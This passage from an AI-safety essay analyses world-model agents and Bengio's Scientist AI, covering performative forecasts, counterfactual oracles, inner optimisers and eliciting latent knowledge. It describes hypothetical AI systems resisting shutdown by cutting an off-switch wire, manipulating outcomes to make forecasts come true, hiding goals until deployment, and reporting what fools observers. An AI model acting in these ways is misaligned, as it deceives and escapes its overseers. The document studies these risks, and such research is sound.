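Models trained on human video similarly predict the body better than its effects. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained models on between 300 and 30,000 hours of first-person recordings. Predictions of the person's hands became accurate, while predictions of the objects they handled improved slowly and remained far behind. In one clip, the best model placed the hands almost exactly right but got the shape of the paper being folded wrong throughout. Giving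 handled objects more weight in training helped, though a large gap remained. This is worrying for a design meant to prevent unintended behaviour, because the planner most needs accurate predictions of how its actions affect things other than its own body.

Part of the difficulty is that recordings of skilled people rarely show wrong actions. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamDojo* that most robot data consists of expert demonstrations, and models trained on it often fail to respond to actions outside the recorded behaviour. They therefore used 44,711 hours of human video. Most of it had no detailed record of actions, so they trained a network to infer substitutes from the changes between frames.

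Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, explain mathematically why more of the same data may not help. In their simplified model, an action a in state s has the outcome

y = u(s) + B · a + noise

Here u(s) is the state's own contribution to the outcome, and B describes the effect of the action. If people always take the same action in the same state, a learner can't tell how much of the outcome comes from each term, however many recordings it has. The same problem arises in the hospital where every severe patient gets the drug.

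One remedy is to return a simulator to an earlier state and try two different actions from it. Subtracting one outcome from the other cancels u(s), which depends only on the state, and leaves B · (a − a′), the effect of the difference between the actions, plus noise. In a simulated world with hidden zones where actions work differently, 1,024 such pairs improved planning more than 1.2 million extra steps of ordinary data did.

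Outside a simulator, nobody can treat a patient, then return to the same starting point and withhold the drug. Randomisation comes closest, because it makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. Both rerunning a simulator and randomising treatment require somebody to take the action missing from the record.

Some robot developers have dropped the separation between predicting and acting. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts video and actions together. On unfamiliar motions, it generalised more than twice as well as leading systems that map images and instructions directly to actions. This result suggests that developers interested only in performance may not keep prediction and action separate, though it doesn't show that DreamZero would beat a separate world model and planner.

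### Letting the learner choose its experiments

The first stage could avoid using surrogates by running its own experiments, as the *knowledge-seeking agents* designed by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau do. They plan ahead like other utility-maximising agents, but they maximise knowledge. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), one advantage is that designers don't have to supply an arbitrary reward.

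*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) describes several utility functions for agents that seek knowledge. In one, the utility of a series of observations is −log ξ, where ξ is the probability that the agent's mixture of models assigned to them. Observations with a probability of 1/2 have a utility of 1 bit, and those with a probability of 1/1,024 have a utility of 10 bits. This works in a deterministic world, where a surprise rules out some of the candidate models. In a world with real randomness, the agent could keep gaining utility by watching coin tosses forever. Another version avoids this problem by basing utility on how much an observation changes the agent's probabilities for the candidate models.

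An agent of the second kind would handle the drug problem well. Suppose two theories predict the hospital's records equally well, but the drug saves lives under one theory and kills under the other. The agent would learn nothing from more records of the same kind but could learn up to one bit from a randomised trial, so it would run the trial. It would also have little reason to delude itself with faked observations, since it could predict them and would learn nothing from them.

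But an agent that plans its experiments has the usual reasons to interfere with people. If the pi machine gained one bit of information at each step instead of one digit, it would still cut the wire to its off switch. Better instruments and more computers would also help it learn. Cutting off a city's electricity would show it how the city reacts, and its utility function includes no penalty for the harm. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for language-model agents, includes knowledge seeking partly because it can be a component of power-seeking.

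An agent that values changes in its beliefs can't expect to gain more information in total than it lacked at the start. Its reason to stay switched on should therefore weaken eventually, though this could take a very long time in a world as complicated as ours. An agent that values calculating digits of pi has no such limit, because the digits never run out.

Hibbard's safety proof doesn't cover an agent that uses predictions of its actions' effects to decide what goes into its own history.

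Acting doesn't guarantee better learning either. *AIXIjs* describes a theorem that some priors are so misleading that a universal agent choosing its own actions never overcomes them. If the prior wrongly assigns a high probability to an action being disastrous, the agent may never try the action and find out. A passive Bayesian learner can overcome any such bias with enough data, but this result is about predicting the data. In the drug example, a learner can predict the record well and still be wrong about what the drug does.

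Designers can get some of the benefit of experiments by fixing a schedule of random choices in advance and having surrogates carry it out. The learner then has no influence over its data, unless the planner's later actions become part of the history. However, a fixed schedule wastes experiments on things the learner already knows. Letting the learner suggest experiments for people to approve would be more efficient, but its output would then include requests meant to change what people do. If training favoured learners whose requests led to better data, it would reward persuasion.

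## Predictions that change what they predict

Hibbard's proof assumes that nothing the model learner reports can raise its own score, because the score is based on a finished record. But people read reports and act on them. If the results of their actions ever affect the scoring, a report could score well by changing the world instead of describing it.

Economists knew of this difficulty long before people worried about AI. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Researchers now call a prediction *performative* if announcing it changes the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction can fulfil itself, as when investors buy a share because its price is forecast to rise, or defeat itself, as when drivers avoid roads where jams are forecast.

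### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability depends on p:

g(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1) · (p − 0.6) · (p − 0.9)

A forecast is self-consistent if g(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 10%, most people leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 90%, enough people withdraw to make the chance 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but publishing 90% is much worse for the bank. The 60% forecast is unstable, because publishing slightly more than 60% pushes the true probability above the published figure.

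Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic. Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, the true value g(p) can't be below 0 when p is 0 or above 1 when p is 1, so an unbroken curve of g(p) must meet the line g(p) = p somewhere. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions efficiently, but that these predictions are not always desirable. The 90% forecast is an example of an undesirable one.

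### What would favour one forecast over another

Forecasters often receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q · (1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't influence the event can reduce only the first term, so their best forecast is the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. But the newspaper's forecast changes q.

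| Published forecast | True probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest penalty. This forecast is slightly false, and it makes a run almost inevitable. Exaggerating lowers the penalty because it makes the outcome more predictable. Moving the announcement from 90% to 91% cuts the penalty by about 0.005 for this reason and adds only about 0.00001 for inaccuracy. Under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, the announcement with the lowest penalty would be about 97%.

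Restricting the forecaster to honest forecasts wouldn't remove the problem. The penalties at 10% and 90% happen to be equal here, but if the higher self-consistent value were 95%, its penalty would be 0.0475, which is lower than the penalty at 10%.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed rules that avoid this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as desired. They also show that no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged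 0.10.

This matters only if something compares forecasts by the penalties they receive after publication. Hibbard's learner, which runs once on a finished record, makes no such comparison. Its forecast may still be wrong, but the error doesn't improve its score. For example, if the record comes from years without published forecasts and suggests a 20% chance of a run, publishing 20% changes the chance to 15.8%.

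Developers usually retrain their models, though. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which they optimise a model, its deployment shifts the data, and they optimise again. Suppose the newspaper first publishes 50%. The true probability is then 47.6%, so the retrained model publishes 47.6%, and later versions drift down towards 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and later versions climb towards 90%. Retraining can therefore end in a self-fulfilling prophecy of disaster even though nothing searched for one. The first forecast determines where retraining ends, regardless of the penalty there.

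Selection after deployment is more dangerous. Suppose a publisher tries different forecasting models in different towns, each with its own bank, and keeps those with the lowest penalties. Models that announce that a run is certain would do best on average, and the publisher would copy them to more towns, even if none of the models had any foresight.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that selection can have this effect even on learners designed to ignore the future. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change in an algorithm's data caused by its own behaviour. They built small tests in which a learner could improve its later results by causing such a shift, but would get worse results in the present.

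In one test, the learner repeatedly guessed two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best guess for the current step was 0 for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but reduced the error later. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, almost never learned to guess this way.

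The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often learned to guess badly now to make later guesses easier. The error measure was the same, and only the training procedure had changed.

In the other test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more at the current step, but cooperating raised the reward at the next step by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the current reward counted and the learner should always have defected. With population-based training, it often cooperated.

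One algorithm failed this test without any selection among learners. Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were high. It then attributed the benefit of the earlier move to the current one. This is the same confounding that made the hospital's life-saving drug look harmful, and it means leaving future rewards out of the objective doesn't always keep them from influencing what a system learns.

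Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that learned to predict users' clicks. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed more, and the audience narrowed faster towards a single type of user. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The simulation made some shift unavoidable, so the evidence is the extra shift that selection produced. The result is only weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real news service.

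As a remedy, the researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner's sacrifice would benefit whichever learner came next. This brought behaviour close to normal in most versions of the two small tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

### An oracle that nobody reads

Another remedy is to score an answer only if nobody has seen it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system that works this way a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After this one answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an *erasure*: the answer stays hidden from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

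R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because if people read it, the reward is 0 whatever they do. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if its answer stays hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

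The drawback is that the oracle's predictions are wrong when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the undisturbed profits almost perfectly. It would therefore forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and after publication the company would earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but more training doesn't lead the network to give it, because the network is trained to predict undisturbed profits.

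The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only when an answer is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get feedback 1,000 times. When an answer is erased, people can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. The design depends on an automatic scoring process that the oracle can't manipulate.

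For warnings, it can be an advantage to ignore how readers will react. Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. They can use a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning to see what they need to prevent. Holtman also proposes a version in which the erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for its calculations.

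### How the Scientist AI is supposed to work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a version of the Scientist AI in 2025 in which a world model generates theories to explain the data, and a neural network called the *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The design borrows from the counterfactual oracle by letting users ask how probable an event would be if someone immediately deleted the system's answer.

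However, the assumption must be consistent with the data. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Under the proposal, the system would therefore reject questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises. It also keeps no memory between questions, which should make it harder for a series of answers to serve a hidden plan.

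Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed three-step design in 2026: contextualising the sources, predicting, and deploying the predictions behind a guardrail.

*Contextualising* means recording every source as either a fact or a *communication act*. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. For example, "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chief executive said on Monday that the bank was sound". Whether the bank is sound remains unknown, and the system must consider its soundness as one possible cause of the statement.

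Suppose 80% of banks are sound, and chief executives call their banks sound 95% of the time when this is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The probability that a chief executive will say "sound" is then 0.76 + 0.18, or 94%. The probability that the bank is sound, given that the chief executive has said so, is 0.76 / 0.94, or about 81%, barely above the original 80%. A language model trained to continue text learns to predict the statement, with its 94% probability, while the Scientist AI should report the 81% when someone asks about the bank. *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio's announcement of the non-profit he founded to develop the Scientist AI, compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

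It is uncertain whether a system would learn this distinction. On many subjects, the data would consist almost entirely of communication acts, with few verified facts to show what "X is true" means. Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to explain many people's statements more compactly than a separate explanation for each statement could. This seems reasonable for rainfall but less convincing for questions on which nearly everyone makes the same mistake, because "people believe X" may then explain the statements as well as "X is true" does. Bengio and colleagues treat their expectation as an assumption that researchers should test.

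In the *prediction* step, the system takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It can do this directly or first propose relevant intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, then estimate their probabilities and average over the results. People can inspect these intermediate statements.

For *deployment*, ordinary program code, which the paper calls a scaffold, determines whether the user gets the answer. The scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and returns "no prediction" if the difference is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets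 no answer.

The paper measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks. An increase from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 30% to 46%. Bengio and colleagues note that the comparison assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a hurricane warning. Many individually acceptable releases could add up to a serious risk, so designers would also have to check the whole series.

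### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The predictor's training must ignore consequences, even though the guardrail takes them into account. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding this sort of accuracy, Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to reward, penalise, rank or select predictors for the real, predicted or desired consequences of using their answers. The publisher's competition between towns would break this rule.

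Consequence-invariant training still allows the predictor to learn to predict consequences, including those of its own announcements. It also allows developers to add what happened after deployment to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. Repeating this retraining can still produce the drift towards a 90% forecast.

The system handles such effects by treating its announced predictions as interventions. If a well-informed analyst predicts a bank run, that is evidence that the bank is weak. If the scaffold sets the published probability of a run to 90%, that number is not new evidence about the bank's accounts, but it may still cause withdrawals. The predictor must learn to answer questions about announcements set in this way, which can change the future but not beliefs about the past. It must not receive any training signal from the effects of its own announcements. The paper suggests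 creating small artificial cases in which predictions influence outcomes and including the results in the data.

With q as the number to publish, the scaffold looks for a solution to

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

Q is the predictor's estimate, and "do" marks publication as an intervention. If the predictor has learned g correctly, the solutions are 10%, 60% and 90%. The scaffold then selects one by a written rule that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer the solution with the least predicted harm, the scaffold publishes 10%.

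Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is above 50%, which cuts the true chance to 10%, and use it otherwise, which raises the true chance to 90%. The scaffold would then look for the forecast with the smallest error.

This is better than leaving the choice to chance or to a score, because people can read the rule and change it. But a system that publishes 10% to prevent a run is still steering the outcome. The rule also depends on a good estimate of g, which is hard to get if past forecasters mostly published high numbers about banks that were already failing.

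LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for deception, since a deceptive predictor would have to give inaccurate answers. The bank example is different because the harmful forecast is just as accurate as the harmless one. If the only accurate forecast is harmful, the guardrail has to withhold it.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Some ways of relabelling future outcomes, such as swapping left and right in a symmetrical world, leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Under the definition, training must not favour a predictor over its counterpart under any such relabelling. In one example, a marker moves along a number line, and the published forecasts affect its direction. A predictor that is unchanged by swapping left and right can't draw the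 marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to draw it towards −5 in the same way. It could still draw the marker towards 0, which the swap leaves in place. The definition therefore doesn't exclude all steering, and Bengio and colleagues concede that it is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski illustrated the worry about predictors in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). An inventor is developing a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. Other characters worry that the machine might make prophecies that come true because people believe them, or might come to favour prophecies that make the world easier to predict. They also worry that its internal parts might compete like traders in a prediction market, where anyone who has bet on an assassination can profit by arranging it.

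Consequence-invariant training removes the pressure to make the world more predictable, because it doesn't reward forecasts for their effects. Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling, and the scaffold's rule has to choose among those that are. The competing parts would get no reward from real events either, but that doesn't prove that training on fixed data can't produce an inner optimiser with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues respond to that danger with their argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

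## Whether a learned model can hide goals of its own

Hibbard's safety proof assumes that the first stage optimises only the stated score. A reader can check this in his formula. If the first stage is a neural network, however, training adjusts billions of weights until the predictions are accurate, and nobody can check the assumption by reading those weights. The network might predict well because it has learned how the world works, but it might also contain a search process with some other goal that accurate predictions help it achieve.

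### Three ways an agent can get into a world model

Any good model of people represents agents. To predict that a burglar will lie to the police, it has to represent what the burglar wants and what the police are likely to believe. Its own prediction can still be honest. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare an ideal predictor, in *The Scientist AI*, to the laws of physics, under which an apple falls the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier that only fits its data has no goal in this sense, but it gains one if its designers arbitrarily give one class double weight.

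An *inner optimiser* is a search procedure inside the learned model that steers the model's predictions towards a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained in *Risks from learned optimization* (2019) how ordinary training could produce one. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a general search procedure can score well on many problems, but the score doesn't determine what the procedure is searching for. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception. In the worst case, the procedure also represents its own training, and gives good answers so that its goal stays intact until deployment.

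The hypothesis that best explains the data could also contain a strategic agent, whose choices supply the predictions. Even a perfect learner would then find that hypothesis, because it is the best explanation. An inner optimiser is easy to confuse with this problem, but it pulls a network away from the best explanation.

| What is inside the model | Hibbard's exact search | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
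| Representations of people and their plans | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| An inner optimiser that pulls predictions away from the best explanation | Impossible | Possible |
| A best explanation that contains a strategic agent | Possible | Possible, if training gets close to the best explanation |

### When the best explanation contains an agent

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits this argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The Solomonoff or universal prior is the one behind Hutter's universal AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

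1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in a few of them.
2. The inhabitants work out that people elsewhere make important decisions using a prior over short programs.
3. They write forecasts of those people's observations in some easily specified place in their own universe. "Simulate this universe and read what is written there" is now a short program that competes to explain the observations.
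4. The forecasts are accurate until a false one would get the inhabitants something they want.

Such a program could be shorter than a straightforward simulation of our own universe, because the straightforward program also has to specify where in the universe the record is. Singling out one bit among Lloyd's 10^120 takes about 399 bits. The inhabitants can avoid much of this extra length by forecasting only records that matter to somebody's decisions, since there are far fewer of those.

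The learner's choice depends on which of the two programs is shorter, and nobody knows which would be. Suppose both explain the record equally well. If the strategic program is 5 bits shorter, Hibbard's prior makes it 4^5, or 1,024, times more probable than the other, so his learner selects it. If it is 5 bits longer, his learner discards it, while a full Bayesian posterior still gives it a weight of about 0.1%.

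The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* prompted a debate about step 2. The objection was that the argument requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The reply was that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem can be solved by both faster and slower methods. This seems right for Hibbard's learner, since exhaustive search is about the slowest method there is.

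Hibbard's memory limit doesn't exclude the strategic program, because the limit can be large enough to simulate a universe, and his prior doesn't penalise long running times. His proposition that the learner reports the highest-scoring program would still hold, but if the strategic program scored highest, the planner would be using a world model controlled by agents inside the simulated universe.

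Christiano's argument is much less likely to apply to trained networks, because no network has the computing power to simulate a civilisation. A more realistic worry is that the data point to a hidden schemer in our own world. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing such a schemer would also predict the harm they do, which would make the guardrail more cautious, and that people could discover the schemer by asking for explanations of the data. This is a good reply about schemers in our world, but it doesn't help against Christiano's, because the inhabitants of the simulated universe would be writing the harm estimates too.

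### A predictor that knows more than it reports

Even a model without goals can also contain information that its outputs leave out. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using a system much like a two-stage agent. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people.

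Suppose that under one of these plans a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real one. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond in place. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since predicting the video required modelling the thief's actions, but people see only the video.

An obvious remedy is to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train it on scenes where they know the answer. ARC points out that two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and reports that. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right, but when the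 thief fools the camera with a picture of the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Mistakes in the training labels can make training favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 scenes and a trick fools them in 20, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator contradicts the 20 mistaken ones. ARC considered remedies such as penalising reporters for using a lot of computation, since simulating a person takes a lot of it. But translation could take even more if the predictor's concepts are very unlike ours.

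Exact search doesn't avoid this problem. Hibbard's learner scores programs only on the observations they output, so the programs' internal states have no labels. His planner then uses the opinions of simulated people, who will also be fooled if they see only the video.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, offers a weaker guarantee than ARC wanted. In his account, the predictor classifies statements as true, false or unknown. Its training labels cover only statements whose truth is certain, so with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be correct. At worst it outputs "unknown" for something it could have deduced, and a guardrail can treat that output as a reason to refuse. For uncertain events such as future harm, users would ask about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether the event's posterior probability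 lies between 90% and 95%.

In ARC's vault example, "the guard watched the video and said the diamond was there" would be a communication act, and "the diamond is there" would be a separate statement. A human simulator would therefore be answering the wrong question. This improves on ARC's set-up, but the system still has to learn what the second statement means. After the talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of such statements would drift, and suggested testing for it.

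As another safeguard, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor's intermediate statements to contribute to its accuracy. An explanation that only sounds good should then conflict with the predictor's other probabilities, and training would penalise the conflict. They concede that knowledge the network can't put into words could stay hidden.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Since they can't rule out an inner optimiser, Bengio and colleagues try to show that a dangerous one is improbable. Their theorem is

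P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. With a limit of 0.7, a predictor that raised the probability of harm from 1% to more than 2% would be dangerous.

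The training loss measures how far a predictor is from the honest Bayesian posterior. The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. *R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band, at any step. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all bands.

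Neither R_shell nor C_bad is known, so the values below are invented. If R_shell is 2^−40, about one in a trillion, and C_bad is 2^10, the bound is 2^10 × 2^−40 = 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If C_bad is 2^35, the bound rises to 2^−5, about 3%. If C_bad is 2^40, the bound is 1 and provides no information. A low bound therefore requires both rarity before training and training that erases only a small part of that rarity.

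The inequality needs little more than a finite C_bad. For it to be reassuring, several other things have to be true:

1. The honest posterior is the only predictor with zero loss, and the loss gives real weight to questions about harm.
2. Dangerous predictors are very rare in every band.
3. Training doesn't concentrate on them, which consequence-invariance is meant to make plausible.
4. Nobody has engineered the prior or the data so that the honest posterior itself steers towards harm.
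5. The guardrail would keep the whole series of answers safe if the honest posterior were behind it.

The last two matter more than they may seem to, because the theorem uses the honest posterior's probabilities to decide which predictors are dangerous. If the posterior were badly wrong about the harm, a predictor that copied it perfectly could count as safe.

A simpler result in the paper's appendix does not depend on training leaving the dangerous fraction small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is, but this holds only in the limit.

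### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users takes 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues use this calculation only to give a sense of scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

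In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio said the guarantee covers anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do without incredible luck. However, R_shell is the fraction in the *worst* band, and a trained predictor ends up in a band with low loss. The few random networks in that band must already be excellent forecasters, so the fact that ordinary random networks can do almost nothing is no evidence that these few are harmless. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee needs this stronger claim, and supports it with an argument about how many ways there are to be wrong.

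A model with a low average loss could still make 10,000 fatal errors. Among a trillion equally weighted questions, that would be one error in 100 million, which would barely affect the average. Giving extra weight to questions about harm makes such errors raise the loss more, but only if training includes questions like the ones that matter later.

### One goal could produce all the errors

The main objection is that a single inner goal could produce all the errors at once. Suppose one in 2^20 predictors in some band (about one in a million) contains a search process that would cause the harm. R_shell is then at least 2^−20, however small the product of the separate error rates is. With C_bad at 2^10, the bound can't be lower than 2^−10, or about 0.1%, which is high for a catastrophe.

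An example from Bengio's talk shows the difficulty. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough, so a random player has about a 10^−200 chance of choosing well 100 times in a row. If the game were twice as long, the chance would be about 10^−400. But a program that searches for winning moves could play the longer game with no change to its code. Similarly, harm that requires many independent errors becomes much less likely as the number of errors required grows, but a search process that produces all of them does not become less likely.

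Bengio and colleagues reply that errors are dangerous only if they form a particular pattern, whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. Such patterns are a tiny share of the ways predictors with the same loss can be wrong. Programs learn to win at Go because training rewards winning, but nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards causing harm, so it could favour the dangerous pattern only by accident. An inner optimiser would also have to show up in the predictor's explanations or keep making errors that the loss penalises.

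The appendix turns this reply into a second bound. Within a band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − d · Ψ)

K measures how well anything visible to the training process, such as gradients, happens to single out dangerous predictors. K_μ measures how far random initialisation favours them, N is the number of dangerous patterns, and the last term measures how rare dangerous predictors are. The exponent d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is astronomically large, so even a small Ψ can make the fraction negligible. However, according to the paper, this rarity can disappear if the dangerous errors lie in directions where predictors vary a lot with little increase in loss.

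That concession is close to the original objection. A network's answers can't change one at a time, because they all depend on the same weights. One internal change can alter thousands of them together. Counting patterns of answers doesn't show which patterns are easy to produce with shared weights.

The reply is more convincing about what an inner goal would be. Even if training produces a search process, nothing pushes that process towards the specified harm. But if the harm is escaping human oversight, many different goals could lead to it. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an optimiser with almost any lasting goal in the outside world has some reason to escape. For the reply to hold, training must rarely produce any such goal, and the paper's argument doesn't establish that.

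### Exclusions, tests and criticism

The theorem covers only misalignment that arises inside a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, misuse, deliberately misleading queries, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors.

The paper proposes testing its assumption that R_shell is small by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many in one band would refute the assumption, but finding none would prove little, because dangerous predictors that made up a fraction of 2^−40 would turn up only about once in a trillion random samples. A second test would check whether gradients or other training statistics distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar losses. If they do, training could be concentrating on the dangerous ones. To test the meaning of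 factual statements, the paper suggests checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

These are sensible tests, but they need a working system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the plan was to start with a rough version that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to. He thought this version would still be useful as a guardrail. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said critics think the approach would be less technically solid in practice and might arrive too late to matter.

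*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that even an honest predictor could be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. This could happen without a hidden goal, so the rarity of dangerous goals would not prevent it, and the guardrail would have to catch the answer. The post also warns that training on human writing produces a system that can play malicious characters. Contextualising the data is a direct but untested response to that problem.

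*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a Scientist AI that screens a more powerful agent's prompts can't reliably block all the harmful ones. Other papers are more favourable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the proposal an architectural bet that a system can become better at explaining without becoming more of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer of protection, to be used with partly independent controls. That seems the right way to use it while nobody knows C_bad or R_shell.

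### Reading the model before planning with it

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes a standalone world model made of symbols instead of network weights, so that people could read it. Studying it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. Ruthenis hopes people could extract knowledge from it, such as how to enhance human intelligence or align AI, without building a superhuman agent.

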